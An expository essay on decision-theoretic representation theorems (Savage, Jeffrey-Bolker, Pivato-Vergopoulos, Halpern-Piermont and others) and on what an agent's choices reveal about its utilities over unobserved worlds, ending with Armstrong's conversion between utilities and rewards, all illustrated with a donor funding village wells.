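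The first postulate requires her to rank all 10³² ways of assigning one of the ten worlds to each of the 32 states. Only 3³² of these, about two quadrillion, give every state a world that could occur in it, meaning one of the three that would result from funding A, B or C. None of these assignments is a constant act, and she can choose only three of them, because she can't see the state before she gives. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have a similar problem when the prizes are complete worlds, because a complete world would already include any draw that selected it.

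*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) shows that two constant acts are enough, as long as one is better than the other and the analyst assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This helps if the analyst can find two coarse consequences that the donor could receive in any state, but not if all the consequences are complete worlds, since then no constant act is possible.

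Other replacements can be just as strange. Fishburn's theory avoids constant acts but needs what Joyce calls mitigators, acts that can offset anything good or bad that might happen. One of them would have to leave the agent indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Joyce thinks we can accept an incomplete ranking if the agent could extend it coherently, but that this doesn't help with options that make no sense. This seems right, because a donor can extend her ranking to programmes she has never heard of, but hardly to an act that makes a well work while it is failing.

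### Ranking propositions instead

Jeffrey's theory avoids these acts because it does not distinguish between states, acts and consequences. A proposition is a set of worlds, and the donor ranks propositions by how good it would be for them to be true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

For example, suppose she again values a working well at 1 and a failed one at 0. The probability that A sends a good report is 0.78, and the probability that it sends a good report and has a working well is 0.72. So "I give to A and receive a good report" has a utility of 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. "I give to A and receive a bad report" has a utility of about 0.36. The average of these two utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the reports, is 0.8, which is the utility of giving to A.

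Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theory has two main axioms. One of them, *averaging*, requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks between them, or level with both if the agent is indifferent between them.

*Impartiality* is less obvious. Suppose X and Y can't both be true and she is indifferent between them. To test whether she considers them equally probable, the analyst picks a proposition Z that is incompatible with both and that she prefers to both, and asks her to compare "X or Z" with "Y or Z". If she considers X more probable than Y, she will prefer "Y or Z", because it gives her a better chance of Z. If she is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", she considers X and Y equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer for every such Z, and also for every incompatible Z that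 she considers worse than X and Y. Broome concedes that this explanation already assumes expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish, but he notes that Savage's fourth postulate has the same weakness.

The theory also assumes that every proposition divides into narrower ones, so no proposition describes exactly one world. The theorem therefore assigns utilities to propositions, which can be as narrow as the analyst likes, but never to a single complete world.

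In return, the donor never has to rank causally impossible options. A gamble in Savage's theory might make tomorrow's weather fine if a coin lands heads, although no coin can control the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey considered the theory's main advantage.

But the preferences pin down less. Suppose the donor has given to B, whose well is as likely to work as to fail. This time the analyst assigns 1 to a working well and −1 to a failed one, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Now change the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, and the utilities to 2/3 and −2. The average is still 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The new numbers also put propositions about B's report in the same order as before:

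| Proposition | Probability, first version | Utility, first version | Probability, second version | Utility, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The well works | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The report is good | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.18 |
| The well works or fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The report is bad | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.175 | −0.86 |
| The well fails | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the first version, she thinks the well has an even chance of success, and success and failure are equally far from the average. In the second, she thinks success is three times as likely as failure, and failure is three times as far from the average. The analyst cannot use any ranking of propositions to determine which version is right.

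In general, if P and U fit her ranking, so do

P′ = P(cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

where P and U are the probability and utility of the same proposition. The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than zero, so that a higher U always gives a higher U′.
- cU + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that its probability remains 1.
- cU + d is greater than zero for every proposition in the ranking, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

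The example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. Bolker proved that every pair that fits the ranking comes from such a transformation.

If c = 0, the second condition makes d = 1. The probabilities then stay the same and U′ = aU + b, which is the usual change of scale and zero. The ranking forces c to be 0 only if utility is unbounded both above and below. In that case, a positive c would make cU + d negative for a bad enough proposition, and a negative c would do so for a good enough one. But an analyst can't easily check whether utility is unbounded. Broome notes that utility can be bounded even if there is no best or worst proposition, and that Jeffrey's own test is hard to interpret.

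With bounded utility, the ambiguity can be very large. In the example, no proposition has a utility above 1 or below −1, so c can be any number between −1 and 1. The probability that the well works becomes (1 + c)/2, which can be anything between 0 and 1. If c = 0.98, the probability is 0.99 and the utilities are about 0.51 and −50. So we can't tell from the ranking alone how likely she thinks the well is to work, only that she doesn't rule out either result.

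The transformation leaves some of her beliefs unchanged. If she is indifferent between two propositions, they have the same U, so the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same number and preserves their ratio. For example, she is indifferent between "works, good report" and "works, bad report", and the first is nine times as probable in every version. The analyst can therefore conclude that she expects a good report from nine out of ten working wells. The transformation also preserves the probability of any proposition that she ranks equally with the certain proposition.

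To recover the rest, the analyst can ask her which propositions she considers more likely. Joyce proves that, under suitable axioms, a ranking by likelihood and a ranking by preference together determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. In the wells example, one answer would be enough. If she says B's well is exactly as likely to work as to fail, then (1 + c)/2 = 0.5, so c = 0. But her answer is a report of a belief, so an analyst who accepts only choices as evidence can't use it. Joyce doesn't mind, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the rules of rational belief to rules about preference.

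Jeffrey and Bolker trace the difference in uniqueness to the richer preferences that other theories start from, which include preferences over gambles that may be causally impossible. So the analyst can ask about such gambles and get unique probabilities, or ask only about real possibilities and accept more ambiguity.

### Matching the theorem to the data

A record of the donor's gifts to A, B and C is too sparse for any of these theorems to apply, so if a utility function fits the record, we can't conclude that it is the only one that does.

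If she has compared lotteries and accepts their stated probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the right one to use. It supports claims about relative differences between consequences. For example, in the standard gamble, going from a failed well to one that is dry in summer was worth 0.7 times as much as going from a failed well to one that has water all year. The theorem doesn't support claims about her beliefs or about consequences that the lotteries left out.

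If the analyst doesn't know the agent's beliefs but can offer her bets, Anscombe and Aumann's theorem is the easiest to use, provided that the agent trusts the roulette wheel. If she trusts no such device, the analyst needs Savage's theorem and many more comparisons. Either theorem lets the analyst report a single probability function, and a utility function up to scale and zero point, as long as each consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. Neither directly supports a claim about her utility over complete worlds, because both use constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, and a complete world includes the state.

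If the data show which propositions the agent would prefer to be true, Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem fits. The analyst can report the agent's preference ranking and the beliefs that stay the same under every transformation the theorem allows. To make claims about other probabilities, or about the relative sizes of utility differences, the analyst also needs either the agent's likelihood judgements or evidence that the agent's utility is unbounded above and below.

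This kind of ranking does not always match what she would choose. Broome describes twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily without affecting the other's choice. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are one of them and think there is a 90% chance that your twin will act as you do. Learning that you will be nice is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and learning that you will be nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Jeffrey's theory therefore ranks "I am nice" higher, although being nasty would earn you more whatever your twin does.

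Broome accepts this objection to Jeffrey's theory as an account of decisions, but not as an account of what would be good news. An analyst should therefore not treat choices as a ranking of news when the agent's act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Joyce's theorem can cover both kinds of ranking, depending on whether the agent supposes she has learned of an act or brought it about.

None of the theorems settles whether the numbers describe the donor's mind. Savage used his first postulate and its successors mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, and called them "a crude and shallow empirical theory" of other people's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that an agent's preferences are best explained by treating the numbers as her actual beliefs and desires. This is more convincing if the numbers also predict choices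 the analyst did not use to calculate them, as the standard gamble's figure of 0.94 does.

A bet on whether A's well works can pay out only if someone checks the well. If nobody ever does, neither Savage's method nor Anscombe and Aumann's can use real bets to measure the donor's probability that it works. The analyst can instead ask how she would bet if someone could check, or look for a theorem that uses only bets on events that somebody will observe.

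## Theorems for agents who cannot observe or describe every event

Savage's theorem requires the donor to rank bets that nobody could settle and to have preferences given any set of states, including sets that nobody could recognise. Several newer theorems require less. Some cover only acts that someone could perform and events that someone could observe. Others start without a list of states and construct one from how the agent ranks options described in sentences.

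### Continuous acts and observable events

*Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception* (Pivato and Vergopoulos, 2018) gives the example of a doctor choosing a drug. The effect of every available drug changes gradually with the patient's blood chemistry, so no drug cures patients with one cholesterol level and does nothing for those whose level is slightly higher. But Savage's proof relies on acts whose outcomes change abruptly like this. The doctor also can't observe every event. She needs to know whether the patient's total cholesterol is below 20 mg/dL, but she can only measure its two components separately. Careful measurement puts one between 7.45 and 8.55 and the other between 10.2 and 11.8, so the total could be anywhere from 17.65 to 20.35.

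Suppose the donor also buys a cool box for the village clinic's vaccines. The state is tomorrow's highest temperature, each act is a choice of box, and the outcome is the share of the vaccine that stays potent. Her thermometer has a mark at 30°C and a small error, which she can reduce but never eliminate by taking more readings. If the temperature is 29.9°C, she will eventually be sure that it is below 30, but if it is exactly 30, no number of readings will rule out that it is slightly higher or lower.

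Pivato and Vergopoulos therefore represent what she can observe by *regular open sets*. An open set contains none of its own boundary. It is regular if adding its boundary and then removing the boundary of the result gives back the same set. "Below 30" and "above 30" are both regular. The set of all temperatures except 30 is not, because adding the missing point gives every temperature, which has no boundary to remove. In this theory, "below 30 or above 30" therefore counts as certain, and "not below 30" means "above 30". With "or" and "not" adjusted in this way, observable events obey the ordinary laws of logic.

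The acts she ranks must be continuous and have bounded outcomes, and she must not be able to learn anything about the state from an act's outcome that she couldn't learn from her instruments. The acts must include every constant act, such as a box that keeps half the vaccine potent in any weather. There must also be enough acts to replace Savage's jumps. For any two boxes, some act must match one exactly below 30 and be as good as the other above 30, although it may need a short stretch to get from one curve to the other. Smooth curves can meet this condition, but polynomials can't, because a polynomial's values on any short stretch determine it everywhere.

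Savage derives preferences given an event from a single ranking, by switching from one act to another at the edge of the event. Here switching would create a jump, so the analyst needs a separate ranking for every observable event. The assumptions about these rankings, in words, are:

- Given any observable event, she can rank any two available acts, her ranking is transitive, and she is not indifferent between all of them.
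- Given any observable event, each act is exactly as good as some constant outcome.
- She can observe whether one outcome is better than another, except in borderline cases.
- If one act yields at least as good an outcome as another in every state of an event, she considers it at least as good given that event. If one outcome is better than another, she prefers to get it for certain, whatever event she has observed.
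- If she is indifferent between two boxes given a temperature below 30, her overall preference between them is the same as her preference given a temperature above 30. The same goes for any other observable event that divides into two.
- Small enough changes in how good an act is on each part of an event don't reverse a strict preference.
- Comparisons between improvements don't depend on the event in which the improvements occur.

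The last assumption lets the analyst measure utility without lotteries. Suppose that raising the potent share from 20% to 50% on days above 30 exactly offsets a certain loss on cooler days. If raising it from 50% to 90% on those days offsets the same loss, the two improvements are worth the same. We can set the value of each at 3 units of utility, and suppose that similar comparisons put the loss at 2 units. If p is her probability that the temperature will be above 30, then 3p = 2(1 − p), so p = 0.4.

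Pivato and Vergopoulos prove that these assumptions hold exactly when she maximises expected utility given each observable event. Her utility is a continuous function of outcomes, fixed up to scale and zero point. Unlike Savage's, it need not be bounded, because each act's outcomes already stay within bounds. Her beliefs form a *credence*, a unique assignment of probabilities to observable events. As in Savage's theory, this uniqueness depends on each outcome being worth the same in every state.

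Because her perception is inaccurate, the credence does not give probabilities to exact temperatures. It gives 0.4 to "above 30" and 0.6 to "below 30", which add up to 1 although neither event includes 30 itself. This doesn't mean she considers exactly 30 impossible. Every act is continuous, so a box's performance just below and just above 30 determines its performance at 30, which her ranking already reflects.

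We can still describe her beliefs with an ordinary probability function if we replace each state with a complete and consistent set of answers to every question she can investigate. One such set puts the temperature below 30 but above 29.9, 29.99 and every other mark short of 30. Another puts it above 30 but below every higher mark. Both are compatible with a temperature of exactly 30, which her instruments can't settle. The result needs a further assumption about which events are observable. A companion paper, *Subjective expected utility with topological constraints* (Pivato and Vergopoulos, 2018), obtains a unique probability over the original states by adding a separate description of how she perceives events.

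Neither version covers a donor who cares how many litres a day A's well would give but has no way to measure it, even indirectly. The theorem assumes that she can observe whether an outcome is better or worse. If she could, giving to A and observing the outcome would tell her how much A's well gives, which is a fact about the state. But the theorem also excludes acts that reveal more about the state than her instruments do. Its assumptions therefore rule out her concern for the well.

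### Programs instead of states

Pivato and Vergopoulos take the states as given. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, object that real decisions rarely come with a list of states, and that an analyst who supplies one may be imposing a view of the problem that the agent doesn't share. They cite a result by Grabiszewski that, in a finite problem, any complete and transitive ranking that meets a monotonicity condition fits expected utility for some choice of states and outcomes. So whether expected utility constrains an agent's choices depends on what the states and outcomes mean.

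Blume and colleagues have the agent rank *programs* instead, such as "If the rains fail, give to A; otherwise give to B." In this program, "the rains fail" is a test, and giving to A is a basic choice. Because tests are sentences, the agent may treat two descriptions of the same event as different events. An analyst can then explain some effects of wording while still using expected utility.

Their main axiom is *cancellation*. Take these two pairs of programs:

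- "A if the rains fail, otherwise B" and "B if the rains fail, otherwise A"
- "always A" and "always B"

Each pair leads to one gift to A and one to B, whether or not the rains fail. So if the donor prefers "A if the rains fail, otherwise B" to "always A", she must also prefer "always B" to "B if the rains fail, otherwise A". In both cases, she would rather give to B when it rains. The axiom extends this reasoning to lists of programs of any length.

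If her ranking satisfies the axioms, the analyst can construct states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function that reproduce it. None of these is unique. Blume and colleagues point out that many sets of states and outcomes fit any nontrivial decision problem, although there is always a standard way to construct one. They also allow for programs that the agent can't compare, which makes the representation even less unique. The utility function applies to whatever outcomes the analyst constructs, which may have nothing to do with wells.

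In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) treat the basic choices as sentences too. The agent ranks instructions to make a sentence true, with or without conditions. For example, a policy-maker might be deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15. This instruction doesn't specify what will happen to jobs or businesses, so she has to fill in the rest. They model her as picking the "closest" state in which the sentence is true, a device philosophers use to interpret claims about what would have happened.

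The analyst can also infer from the donor's ranking which states count as close. If, in a dry year, she is indifferent between "put a well in the north or the south of the village" and "put a well in the north", the analyst treats a northern well as at least as close as a southern one. Besides cancellation, the axioms require that this closeness relation be transitive, that making something true when it already is changes nothing, and that a full description of the current situation determines how she interprets a vague instruction.

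The resulting utility function assigns numbers to states, which are complete descriptions in the agent's language. It resembles a utility over worlds, but the theorem guarantees only that such a function exists. In the proof, a state records the situation both before and after the action, so the utility of an outcome can depend on the earlier situation. Cancellation yields only the product of a situation's probability and the utility of what the agent does in it. Suppose this product is 2 for giving to A in a dry year. The probability of a dry year could then be 0.2 with a utility of 10, or 0.5 with a utility of 4. The proof allows any nonzero probabilities for the starting situations.

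### Recovering causal beliefs

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) uses a language in which the analyst can recover something more definite. It describes the world with variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. *Exogenous* variables, such as rainfall, have causes outside the model. The agent ranks interventions that set other variables to chosen values, and she can make an intervention conditional on any variable, including an exogenous one. The analyst uses her preferences about what to change as evidence, whereas other results extract a world model from how competently an agent acts.

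Suppose the pump on a village well has broken and the well gives no water. The analyst offers the donor a choice between "repair the pump" and "repair the pump and also make the water flow". If she believes that repairing the pump is enough, she will be indifferent, because the extra intervention adds nothing. The analyst then offers her a choice between "repair the pump" and "repair the pump and also stop the water". If she was indifferent in the first choice but has a preference in the second, the analyst can conclude that she thinks the repair would make the water flow. If she is indifferent in both, she might not care about the water.

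The axioms include cancellation and a requirement that every such test has at least one answer. Other axioms rule out circular causation and uncertainty about the equations, so all her uncertainty concerns the exogenous variables. Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking that satisfies the axioms can be represented by a causal model, a probability function over the exogenous variables, and a utility function over complete settings of all variables. If every test has exactly one answer, the causal model is unique for all exogenous conditions that matter to her preferences.

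The uniqueness result covers only agents who care at least a little about every variable in the model, even after any intervention on the others. A donor who cares only about water fails this condition, because once an intervention has made the water flow, she no longer minds whether the pump is broken.

Halpern and Piermont don't claim that the probabilities or utilities are unique. No intervention changes the rainfall, and the utility of an outcome can depend on it, so the analyst can again change the probabilities and offset this by changing the utilities. If the analyst doubles the probability of a dry year and halves all the utilities in dry years, their products stay the same, and the figures for wet years can be adjusted in the same way. So the analyst may learn exactly what the donor thinks a repair would do, but not how likely she thinks a drought is.

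### Contingencies coarser than the analyst's states

An agent may also think in broader categories than the analyst does. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, show how preferences given different pieces of information can reveal these categories. In their example, a firm will pay one dividend at the end of the year and then close. The analyst distinguishes three states:

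| State | Dividend per share | Mid-year profit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand, and the firm expands | $4 | Low, because expansion is costly |
| Strong demand, and the firm does not expand | $2 | High |
| Weak demand | $1 | Low |

An investor will pay for an option that is worth something only if the dividend is $4. But after a report of low profits, she will pay no more than $1 for a share. No probabilities fit both choices. The option would be worthless to her if she thought expansion had no chance, so she must give it some chance. Since low profits are compatible with expansion, a share would then be worth more than $1 to her after the report.

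Perhaps she thinks of strong demand as a single *contingency*. In one version of the model, each state has a weight within its contingency, and the agent discards a contingency if the states that fit the new information have too little weight. Suppose expansion has a weight of 0.3, no expansion has 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. A low-profit report leaves a weight of only 0.3, so she discards strong demand and values a share at $1. A high-profit report leaves 0.7, so she keeps the whole contingency and values a share at 0.3 × $4 + 0.7 × $2 = $2.60. The analyst would value it at $2, because high profits rule out expansion.

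To find the agent's contingencies, the analyst checks which states she still treats as possible after each piece of information. A state still counts as possible if changing what an act yields in that state alone can change her preferences. States that always remain or drop out together belong to the same contingency. Minardi and Savochkin show that this method identifies the contingencies uniquely. Their result requires at least three contingencies, so this example is slightly too small for it to apply. The agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility, but she must carry out her plans as information arrives, and the information must not change how she divides up the possibilities.

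The method requires a ranking for every event, which means 1,024 rankings if there are ten states. It also assumes that the agent's categories are never finer than the analyst's. If two actions have the same outcome in each of the analyst's states, the agent must treat them as interchangeable. An analyst whose states and outcomes leave out whether the well works therefore can't discover that the donor cares about it.

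In *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2018) takes as given the agent's categories, which may come from the wording of the options or from her own reports. He derives unique probabilities for the states she currently has in mind and utilities, unique up to scale and zero point, for the outcomes. When she thinks of a new possibility, the old ones keep their relative probabilities. For example, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.54 and 0.36 if the new possibility has a probability of 0.1. Dietrich's theorem gives a more definite utility function than Minardi and Savochkin's general result, but the analyst must already know how the agent divides up the world.

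### What the recovered utilities cover

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What is unique | What has utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivato and Vergopoulos | Continuous acts, given each observable event | Credence, and utility up to scale and zero | Outcomes whose relative merits she can observe |
| Blume and colleagues | Programs made of tests and basic choices | Neither the states nor the outcomes | Outcomes the analyst constructs |
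| Bjorndahl and Halpern | Instructions to make sentences true | Nothing that the theorem guarantees | Complete descriptions, including the earlier situation |
| Halpern and Piermont | Interventions on variables | The causal model, if every test has one answer | Complete settings of the variables |
| Minardi and Savochkin | Acts, given each event | The agent's contingencies | Acts within each contingency, or outcomes in the expected-utility version |

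An analyst who mainly wants to measure utility should use Pivato and Vergopoulos's theorem if outcomes vary continuously and the agent can tell better outcomes from worse ones. The other theorems in the table are more useful for learning how the agent describes the world or what she thinks causes what.

Utilities over complete descriptions can cover some facts that the agent never learns. The donor could leave instructions for an engineer: "If A's well has failed, repair it, and don't tell me." She can rank such instructions without ever hearing what happened.

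If she pays for a repair on these terms, she may still not care about the well itself. A donor who values only her estimate that the well works would also pay, because knowing that she had ordered repairs would raise it. The language-based theorems attribute her choice to the well only because their descriptions leave out which instruction she gave, so her utility can't depend on that instruction. An analyst who included the instruction in the descriptions would again have two explanations for her choice.

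People can have preferences about facts that nobody can discover or change. Suppose the donor hopes that a traveller who died centuries ago found water where the village now stands. Under Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem, she would have to rank an instruction to make this true. Halpern and Piermont could treat it as an exogenous variable, but she would still have to rank instructions such as "if the traveller found water, give to A; otherwise give to B", which nobody could carry out.

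Ranking these impossible instructions still wouldn't show whether she is glad that the traveller found water. Suppose we add 100 to the utility of every complete setting in which the traveller found water. Since no intervention can change the past, the expected utility of every instruction rises by the same amount, 100 times the probability that this happened, and her ranking stays the same.

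## Working out what unobserved worlds hide from the analyst

The donor's choices reveal nothing about her hopes for the long-dead traveller, because nothing she does affects him. Her gift does affect whether the village gets water. Even so, an analyst who knows her whole world model and how she would rank every policy can't tell whether she cares about the well or only about what she observes, unless the analyst restricts what her utility can depend on.

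### Averaging over what she never learns

Suppose the donor maximises the expected value of u, a utility over worlds. We can calculate the expected utility of a policy in two steps. First, take one complete history h and average u over the worlds in which it occurs, weighting each world w by its probability given h:

ū(h) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | h) × u(w)

This average is the history's *induced utility*. Second, average the induced utilities, weighting each history by its probability under the policy π:

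expected utility of π = the sum, over all complete histories h, of P(h | π) × ū(h)

The second formula contains ū but not u. Suppose another agent has the same world model but cares only about her own history, and values each history at ū(h). She gives every policy the same expected utility as the donor does, so the two agents rank all policies alike, including random ones. The gaps in expected utility between policies are also the same, so if both agents sometimes err, and err less when more is at stake, their mistakes follow the same pattern.

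The argument assumes that a policy affects the world only through the actions it leads to, which is why P(w | h) doesn't depend on π. Once we know that the donor gave to A and received a good report, the probability of each world is the same whether she planned the gift or tossed a coin. The assumption would fail if the drillers could read her mind and worked harder for donors who would never have considered C. The analyst would then have to include her plan in the history. If the donor chooses acts for their effects, the probabilities must also describe what would happen if she performed them, rather than what performing them would be evidence of.

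John Wentworth probably wrote this argument, which appeared in the discussion under his essay *The Pointers Problem*. A reader had suggested to him that the essay's problem was connected with their earlier discussion of "locality", and he replied by putting that suggestion into equations. The reader was probably the blogger adamShimi, who was writing a series on goal-directed systems. Wentworth also commented on one essay in that series, *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi 2020).

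*Locality of goals* defines the locality of a goal by how far from a system one would have to look to check whether it has achieved the goal. Making its own sensor read 23 is a very local goal, keeping a room at 23°C is less local, and preventing every death from cancer is hardly local at all. The averaging argument implies that for any goal about distant facts, there is a goal about the agent's own observations and actions that produces the same behaviour.

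### Three donors

The donor gives once, to A, B or C, and the original table of probabilities holds. The induced utility depends on what she cares about. If she values a working well at 1 and a failed one at 0, the induced utility is the chance that the well works, given the programme and the report. For A, the two induced utilities match those from Jeffrey's theory.

| Complete history | Probability, given the programme | Induced utility |
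|---|---|---|
| A, good report | 0.78 | 0.923 |
| A, bad report | 0.22 | 0.364 |
| B, good report | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| B, bad report | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| C, good report | 1 | 0.3 |

Three donors differ in what they value. The first values working wells. The second values good reports at 1 and bad ones at 0, whichever programme sends them. The third values each pair of programme and report at the number in the last column, and doesn't care about the village.

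| Donor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values working wells | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Values good reports | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Values programme-and-report pairs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A choice between A and C identifies the second donor, who gives to C. No choice distinguishes the first donor from the third, because their expected utilities for A, B and C are the same. For example, the third donor's expected utility for A is 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.8, which equals the first donor's.

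Bad news about A need not separate the first donor from the third, even though the third values histories at fixed numbers. Suppose an inspector might warn the donor, before she gives, that only 20% of A's wells work. After a warning, the first donor switches to B. The warning is an observation, so it belongs to the history. The chance that the well works given "warned, gave to A, good report" is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43, and with a bad report it is 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. If the third donor values these longer histories at those numbers, A is worth 0.2 to her after a warning, and she switches to B as well. The same method works for any news the world model allows for, so only a change in the model itself could separate the two donors.

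The third donor's numbers also differ from how confident she will later feel. Suppose someone sells a pill that would make a donor certain, after giving, that the well works. The first donor won't buy it, because it does nothing for the well. The third won't either, because taking the pill is part of her history and doesn't make the well more likely to work, so "gave to A, took the pill, good report" still has a value of 0.923. A donor who values her own later confidence would buy it. A similar point came up in the discussion under *Utility versus Reward function*, where a reader worried that an agent might do well by its own standard if it erased its memory. The reply was that this would tempt only an agent that tries to maximise its *belief* about expected utility.

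### The posterior matrix

A single table, the *posterior matrix*, describes everything that averaging hides. It has one row for each complete history and one column for each world, and each entry is the probability of that column's world given that row's history. Here it has five rows and ten columns. The row for "A, good report" contains 0.923 for the world in which the well works, 0.077 for the one in which it fails, and eight zeros.

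If we write a utility over worlds as a list of ten numbers and multiply it by this matrix M, we get the list of five induced utilities. Two utilities u and v with Mu = Mv therefore lead to the same choices under every policy, whatever the numbers in u and v look like. They can even disagree about whether a working well is a good thing. Consider a fourth donor who, for any given programme and report, would rather the well had failed:

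| Complete history | Utility if the well works | Utility if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good report | 0 | 12 | 0.923 |
| A, bad report | 0 | 0.571 | 0.364 |
| B, good report | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B, bad report | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| C, good report | 0 | 0.429 | 0.3 |

Each number in the third column is the chance that the well works divided by the chance that it fails. After a good report from A, these chances are 12/13 and 1/13, so the utility of failure is 12 and the average is 12/13, or 0.923. The fourth donor gives to A, just as the first does, but she does so because a failed well that A has reported as a success would delight her more than enough to make up for its being unlikely. This is a bizarre thing to want, but even the full ranking of policies doesn't rule it out.

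In a related result, *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour* proves that nobody can infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how harmful or fair the system believes its own decisions are, such as whether it believes it is sharing resources equitably. That result concerns beliefs, whereas the fourth donor has the same beliefs as the first and differs only in what she wants.

If Mu = Mv, then the difference d = u − v satisfies Md = 0. Each world contains its full history, so it has a nonzero probability in at most one row of M. The rows therefore put independent conditions on d, and the number of hidden dimensions is the number of worlds minus the number of complete histories, which here is 10 − 5 = 5. Each history has one hidden dimension, which trades off the value of a working well against that of a failed one. If each history left open a million possible worlds, it would have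 999,999 hidden dimensions.

If the analyst reduced the ten worlds to "works" and "fails", the matrix would have two columns, the five rows would overlap, and nothing would be hidden at this step. This is why restrictions on utility can make recovery possible. But leaving history out of the worlds assumes that it doesn't affect utility. One reader of *Utility versus Reward function* gives the example of killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. Someone may prefer a world that has always contained the happier people, yet think it would be terrible to bring them about in this way. A utility that depends only on how things end up can't represent both views.

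### Observations the donor doesn't control

The analyst can't recover all of the induced utility either. Suppose the donor learns before she gives whether this year's rains have failed. No policy affects the rains so, as with the traveller, we can add one constant to the value of every history that begins with failed rains, and a different constant to the value of every history that begins with good rains, without changing her ranking of policies.

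Since the analyst knows how likely dry and wet years are, the analyst can still work out from her full ranking of policies how much more she minds the difference between A and C in a dry year than in a wet one, but not whether she would rather the year were dry.

Each observation that can follow an action also has a constant that the analyst can't determine, but these constants must average to zero, weighted by the observations' probabilities. For example, if we give to A, the report is good with probability 0.78 and bad with probability 0.22. We can then add 0.22 to the value of "A, good report" and subtract 0.78 from that of "A, bad report". The average for A stays at 0.8, because 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.22 × 0.78. If the constants didn't cancel, giving to A would become more or less attractive, and the analyst could detect this.

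In the original example, the donor has no news before she gives. Of the ten dimensions of her utilities over worlds, five concern the well, given the history, and two concern the report, one for A and one for B. That leaves only three, the expected utilities of the three programmes.

### Utilities and rewards

Engineers who train machines by trial and error usually specify a reward for each step rather than a utility over worlds. A reward depends only on what the agent has seen and done so far. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong asks when the two lead to the same behaviour. He assumes finite sets of actions and observations, and an agent that is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it makes no mistakes in working out what its beliefs imply. He proves four theorems:

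| Starting point | Horizon | Condition | What has the same best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Finite, and known to the agent | None | A utility over worlds |
| Utility | Finite, and known to the agent | None | Rewards |
| Discounted rewards | Infinite | The rewards are bounded | A bounded utility over worlds |
| Utility | Infinite | The distant future matters less and less | Discounted rewards, which may be unbounded |

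Going from rewards to utility is easy. We give each world the total reward along its history, discounting later rewards if the horizon is infinite.

Armstrong converts utility to rewards by choosing a comparison policy, which can be any policy. The reward at each step is the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows this policy from then on. Suppose the first donor's comparison policy is to give to A. Her expected utility starts at 0.8. If she gives to A and gets a good report, it rises to 0.923, for a reward of 0.123. If the report is bad, it falls to 0.364, for a reward of −0.436. If she gives to C, it falls to 0.3, for a reward of −0.5. The expected rewards from A, B and C are 0, −0.3 and −0.5, which are her original expected utilities minus 0.8. These rewards can be calculated without looking at the well, because they depend on how her action and the report change its chance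 of working.

Over a finite horizon, these changes add up to the final expected utility minus the initial one. The agent has no decisions left at the end, so the final expected utility doesn't depend on the comparison policy. An infinite horizon has no end, so Armstrong requires utility to *asymptotically ignore the future*, meaning that the agent's actions after a late enough date make as little difference to expected utility as we like.

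His counterexample shows what can go wrong without this condition. In the wells example, suppose the donor gives every year forever, and her utility is 1 if she never gives to C and 0 if she ever does. Suppose also that the comparison policy is to give to C every year. Whatever she has done so far, her expected utility is 0 if she follows this policy from then on. Every reward is therefore 0, and an agent with these rewards is indifferent between all policies. The original donor isn't indifferent, because she can get a utility of 1 by always giving to A.

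The recipe works for this utility if we compare with always giving to A. It then yields a single penalty in the year she first gives to C. But some utilities have no equivalent rewards. Suppose her utility is 1 if she gives to A in infinitely many years and 0 otherwise. If total discounted rewards matched this, a long enough run of gifts to A would bring the running total close to its higher value, and a long enough run of gifts to C would bring it back close to its lower one. By alternating such runs, she could keep the total from ever settling, even though she would give to A infinitely often and so have utility 1.

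Even when equivalent rewards exist, they may grow without limit. Suppose a gift to A adds 1/2 to her utility in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 1. If rewards lose two thirds of their weight each year, the reward for a gift to A has to grow by half each year to match these amounts.

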